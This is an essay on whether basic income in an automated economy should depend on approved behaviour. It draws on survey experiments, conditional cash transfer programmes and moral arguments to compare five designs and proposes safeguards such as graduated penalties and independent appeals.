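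That protection lasts only as long as elections are free, and a government that controlled most voters' incomes would have an unusual means of pressuring them. Women in Peru believed they had to march in political parades to keep receiving 200 soles every two months. This risk is one reason some people want citizens to own capital. Trammell and Ho rank the options by how much control each gives citizens. A UBI leaves people relying mainly on their vote. A state-owned fund adds a shareholder's rights, which the state exercises for them, and personal holdings let people vote their own shares and collect dividends wherever the company moves. Their most extreme example gives each citizen a switch that could shut down some piece of machinery, as a replacement for the strike. They mean it as an illustration and acknowledge the immense risks.

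An income that depends on approved behaviour would give people less control than a universal basic income, because the payer could stop one person's money without affecting anyone else's. Mureithi warns that even a guaranteed payment could become a convenient way for companies to win acceptance of automation while a few people keep the ownership and the gains. Attaching conditions would leave ownership just as concentrated and give the payer power over each recipient.

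Voting also protects the size of the payment better than it protects people who lose it. Pensions are popular partly because nearly everybody expects to be old. Few people expect to be a carer whose records do not match, or a man whose way of life is not on the approved list. Torry estimates that Atkinson's conditions would exclude about one person in a hundred. A majority that met those conditions easily could vote to keep them strict.

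## Which design would the evidence favour?

A government that wants to pay for approved behaviour does not have to make the whole of anybody's income depend on it. It could choose among at least five designs:

1. Full income on condition: everything a person receives depends on approved behaviour.
2. Participation income: everyone who does something on a broad list, such as Atkinson's, gets the payment.
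3. A floor with a supplement: an unconditional payment covers basic needs, and approved behaviour earns something extra.
4. A labelled payment: the government says what the money is for and checks nothing.
5. Unconditional income or ownership shares: everyone gets money, or a stake in what machines produce, whatever they do.

The evidence favours a high unconditional floor with a small conditional supplement. Where officials cannot check the behaviour cheaply, it favours a payment labelled as being for that behaviour, with no condition attached. But people also support or oppose conditions for moral reasons, and evidence about results cannot settle those disagreements.

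### The moral case for conditions

According to a review of Stuart White's book *The Civic Minimum* on the Citizen's Income Trust website, White argues that fairness between citizens requires people who enjoy a high minimum share of what society produces to contribute in return. In White's view, someone who could contribute but lives on an unconditional income is exploiting the people who work.

According to *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, White accepts that the objection has little force against an income funded by taxes on natural resources and past wealth. But White thinks these assets could not pay for an adequate income, so much of the money would have to come from people's jobs. One might say that a scarce job is also an asset, and that everybody has a claim to part of its value. White replies that a job yields nothing until somebody does the work, so those who want a share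 of the return should cooperate too.

Full automation would undermine this reply. If machines produced nearly everything, the income would come from assets, and few people would be working to support an idle neighbour. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income*, White also finds that three replies to the objection, one of which concerns inherited assets, together make a powerful answer. White adds that there may be other reasons of justice for conditions. One possible reason is that some work, such as sitting with the dying, would remain and everyone should do a share of it.

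Kai-Fu Lee argues for a stipend on the grounds that everyone needs to feel that their existence is meaningful, and that people wrongly learned from the Industrial Revolution to get this feeling mainly from hard work. He would judge a job partly by what it adds to society and would remove the stigma of service work. As SF Magazine describes it, his stipend would reward socially useful activity as wages now reward economically productive activity. For a carer, the recognition might matter as much as the money.

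Conditions could also help people act on their own long-term aims. One reader of the forum post about credits for personal growth welcomed "a bit of paternalism" that rewards people's short-term selves for doing what is good for their long-term selves. The reader suggested that in a rich society the main obstacles to a fulfilling life may be internal. This argument works best when people choose the condition themselves. A man who wants to learn the cello might ask to lose 50 dollars in any month when he does not practise. He would have less reason to welcome a rule that made his rent depend on practising.

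### The moral case for paying everyone

Supporters of unconditional payment value security first. People who know that next month's money will arrive can sign a lease or leave a violent partner without considering how an official will see it. Supporters also value the freedom to define a good life. Citizens disagree about whether prayer, gardening or competitive chess is a worthwhile way to spend a decade, and an unconditional income does not require a committee to decide. Unconditional payment is also cheap to run, because nobody has to list approved activities or check who does them.

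A German trial offers some support. CTV News' *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income* reports that recipients worked the same hours as before but felt they had more time for sleep, volunteering and the people they loved. Recipients, particularly women, also reported more autonomy. However, they may not have volunteered more, and they were still working.

Some feminists object that an unconditional income pays a person who cares for others no more than one who does not. McGann and Murphy cite Ingrid Robeyns, who worries that it could reinforce traditional gender roles and lead more women to give up their jobs. Women leaving their jobs would matter less if few people had jobs, but a woman who nursed both her own parents and her husband's would still receive the same income as her husband.

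### Do conditions win public support?

Atkinson accepted a condition because he thought voters would demand one. Asking people whether they support a basic income does not test this well. *Who's in for no strings?* argues that people may support the idea and still prefer something else. Several researchers have therefore shown people invented schemes with randomly varied features and asked them to rate the schemes or choose between them.

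Dutch voters seem to agree with Atkinson. Research published by Tilburg University in 2023 found that most voters, whatever their politics, preferred a participation income to an unconditional one. They also strongly opposed any basic income below the current subsistence minimum. In *The design of welfare*, Collewet, Fairley and colleagues (2024) asked 2,057 Dutch people to divide 100 points between two welfare systems, for each of eight pairs. A system that required recipients to look for work got about 50 per cent more points than an otherwise identical one that did not. Respondents also wanted recipients to do something useful, unpaid, in return for their benefits.

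In *Between ideology and self-interest*, Busemeyer and Rinscheid (2025) asked 4,500 people in Germany to rate three invented basic income schemes each. Schemes with no conditions were the most popular, and even a requirement to train or volunteer lowered support. Busemeyer and Rinscheid note that most studies elsewhere find the opposite, and suspect the difference arises because Germans remember the Hartz reforms of 2005, which attached strict and unpopular conditions to unemployment benefits.

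Nettle, Chrisp and colleagues, in *What do British people want from a welfare system?*, gave 800 adults in Britain 15 choices each between two welfare schemes. Requiring people to look for work made no significant difference to respondents' choices. The effect on poverty mattered most, and the typical respondent would accept a basic rate of income tax of 50 per cent if poverty fell far enough. The respondents were volunteers from an online survey site, though weighting their answers by how they had voted barely changed the results.

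Two studies in Brazil, the home of Bolsa Família, disagree about the size of the effect:

- Roost (2025), in *Social Acceptance of Social Transfer Policies*, surveyed 2,401 people and found that conditions clearly raised support. A course in personal finance was among the popular ones, while 15 hours a week of building work added least.
- Zucco, Luna and Baykal (2020), in *Do Conditionalities Increase Support for Government Transfers?*, found that in Brazil and Turkey conditional transfers were only marginally more popular than similar unconditional ones.

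Both studies found that richer people care more about conditions. Zucco and colleagues found a larger effect among people they prompted to see themselves as different from recipients. In Germany, conditions put off people on low incomes more than those on high incomes. If most adults lived on the payment, fewer voters could see recipients as a separate group, so demand for conditions might fall. The surveys cannot confirm this, because all their respondents live in societies where most income comes from work.

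The source of the money also affects support. Taxing the rich was by far the most popular funding option in Germany, and Brazilians were nearly 15 per cent more likely to choose a scheme that raised company taxes instead of income tax. A payment funded from the profits of automated companies might therefore win votes even without conditions. It would also largely avoid White's objection.

People may support a programme more when they know it is hard to claim. *Does Administrative Burden Influence Public Support for Government Programs* (2019) reports an American experiment on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. People who learned about the burdens it places on claimants viewed the programme and its recipients more favourably, though the effect depended on their political party. Politicians could therefore gain by making the checks more visible, even when the paperwork excludes families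 who meet the condition.

Mexico ended Prospera even though the programme attached conditions to its payments and researchers had mostly found, over two decades, that it kept children in school. Total spending stayed about the same, so in this one case the money lasted longer than the conditions.

### Five designs on four tests

The table compares the designs on the assumption that each supplies most people's income. Its entries are forecasts, because they combine results from much smaller programmes with calculations for larger payments.

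| Design | Behaviour changed | People left without income | Room for gaming | Power given to officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full income on condition | Most | Everyone who fails, rightly or wrongly | Most, since a false record is worth a whole income | Most |
| Participation income | Little, since most people already qualify | About 1 in 100, plus people who fail by mistake | Large for care and informal volunteering | Large if they check strictly, small if they do not |
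| Floor with a supplement | Some, if people can do it once they decide to | Nobody | Limited by the size of the supplement | Limited to the supplement |
| Labelled payment | Uncertain, and large only where people are already inclined to do it | Nobody | Almost none, since there is no record to fake | Small |
| Unconditional income or shares | Only what having more money changes | Nobody, unless they sell their shares or the shares lose their value | Almost none | Least |

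Making people's full income conditional does best on the first test, but more compliance does not always bring the intended result. Collewet and colleagues summarise research showing that cuts to unemployment benefits get people to look harder for work, but that the jobs they then take tend to be lower-level and more often temporary. In Norway, making lone mothers work for their benefits raised their employment and earnings overall but harmed a sizeable minority. A scheme with no income floor would not protect such a minority.

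The case for a participation income is weaker than its popularity suggests. The policy mostly pays people for what they already do, and checking the rest faces the trilemma that De Wispelaere and Stirton identified. Its main advantage is political, and the German and British surveys suggest that this advantage depends on the country.

The labelled payment is the hardest to judge. It worked in Morocco as a small extra sum for each child over two years, but nobody knows whether an adult would still notice a label on their entire monthly income after 20 years. Labels are cheap enough to try, however, and a government could attach one to a small separate payment, such as a "neighbour's allowance" paid every December.

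Unconditional income does best on three of the four tests, and its supporters would say the other is the wrong test because they do not want the payment to steer anybody. The choice between unconditional income and a floor with a supplement therefore depends on whether society badly needs more of some behaviour that a modest payment can produce.

### A floor and a supplement in numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a government can spend an average of 1,860 dollars a month on each adult. It could give everyone that amount, or it could set a floor of 1,800 dollars and add 200 for anyone who spends 20 hours a month helping children to read at a local school.

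Out of every 100 adults, 10 would help without being paid, and the supplement raises this to 30. The floor costs 180,000 dollars and the supplement 6,000, so the total is the same 186,000 as before. The children get 20 more helpers, or 400 more hours of help a month. The 30 helpers each have 140 dollars more than under the equal payment, and the 70 other adults each have 60 less. Those 70 give up 4,200 dollars in total, or 10.50 for each extra hour of help, not counting the cost of checking. Voters can decide whether the reading help is worth that without putting anyone's rent at risk.

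The supplement should also be too small to make faking the record worthwhile for most people. For care at home, a supplement that small would not persuade a reluctant carer, and a larger one would attract false claims. It would therefore be better to label the money as being for care without checking that care is given, or to make an unconditional payment to anyone whose relative has a recorded disability.

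The next table shows what happens to a person who is due 2,000 dollars a month and has met every requirement, but whose record goes missing. Officials take three months to correct the error. The person pays 900 dollars a month in rent and has no savings. The last column uses the same rule as before, with the loss of an Ecuador-sized payment set at 1.

| Share of income that is conditional | Income while the record is wrong | Left after rent (normally 1,100) | Lost over three months | Harm of the loss |
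|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 | Cannot pay the rent | 6,000 | Too large for the rule to measure |
| 40 per cent | 1,200 | 300 | 2,400 | 5.4 |
| 10 per cent | 1,800 | 900 | 600 | 1.1 |

A mistake that stops 40 per cent of the income takes away nearly three-quarters of what the person normally has left after rent. If only 10 per cent is at stake, the loss is unpleasant, but the person can probably wait for the correction.

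A small supplement still treats some people unfairly. A woman who is too ill to help at the school will receive less than her neighbours for life. The government could pay her the supplement automatically, but somebody would have to verify her illness, as in Nebraska. If an official wrongly refused her, she would lose 200 dollars a month but keep the floor.

The floor must also stay high enough to live on. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year and the government left the floor at 1,800 dollars, it would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years. People would come to need the supplement, and the voluntary scheme would become compulsory in practice without any vote. Linking the floor to prices would prevent this. McGann and Murphy would pair income support with universal basic services, which give everyone essentials such as health care without their having to buy them. These services would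 also protect people, since a missing form would not stop someone seeing a doctor.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Graduated penalties have the most evidence behind them. Bolsa Família starts with a warning that does not reduce the payment, and children attended school more after other families received penalties, including warnings. The public also seems to prefer mild penalties. In Dutch law, the standard sanction for claimants who do not cooperate is losing the whole benefit for a month, although municipalities often make exceptions. Collewet and colleagues found that people preferred some sanction to none, but that support fell as the cut grew, and a cut of 100 per cent was no more popular than no sanction.

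Automatic reinstatement means payment resumes as soon as a person meets the condition again. Malawi's conditional programme worked this way and still kept more girls in school, whereas Bolsa Família could make an expelled family wait 18 months. The Malawian result suggests that a condition can work without expulsion, although no experiment has compared fast and slow reinstatement within the same programme.

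The evidence for independent appeals comes mostly from places that lacked them. Peruvian mothers could not safely complain about a manager who filled in their forms, and Australians spent years fighting debts that rested on an unlawful calculation. Whoever hears an appeal should therefore be independent of the office that made the record. Payment should also continue until the decision, because repaying someone three months later does not reverse an eviction. Some people who had failed the condition would be paid for longer, but with a 200-dollar monthly supplement and a three-month appeal, each would cost the government at most 600 dollars.

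Citizens and claimants could also help to set the criteria, as McGann and Murphy propose. The Dutch trust experiments are encouraging, but Collewet and colleagues found that the Dutch public slightly preferred to have the municipality, rather than the recipient, choose the useful activity. A citizens' panel might therefore approve what its members already do and exclude other useful activities, such as mending neighbours' bicycles. Reserving seats on the panel for people who have lost a payment might help, though this is untested.

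Ending payments for proxies that stop tracking the goal is the safeguard governments are least likely to adopt on their own. Mexican officials learned early that grants for primary school changed little, but they extended them to more villages anyway. A supplement could instead expire after, say, five years unless an independent study showed that the goal itself had improved. For the reading helpers, the study would have to test the children's reading, since the hours of help would rise whether or not the children learned anything.

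The law should also specify where the money goes when a supplement expires. When Mexico replaced Prospera with flat grants, the poorest places lost most of their transfer money. If the money from an expired supplement went into the floor, the government could drop a failed condition without cutting anyone's basic income.
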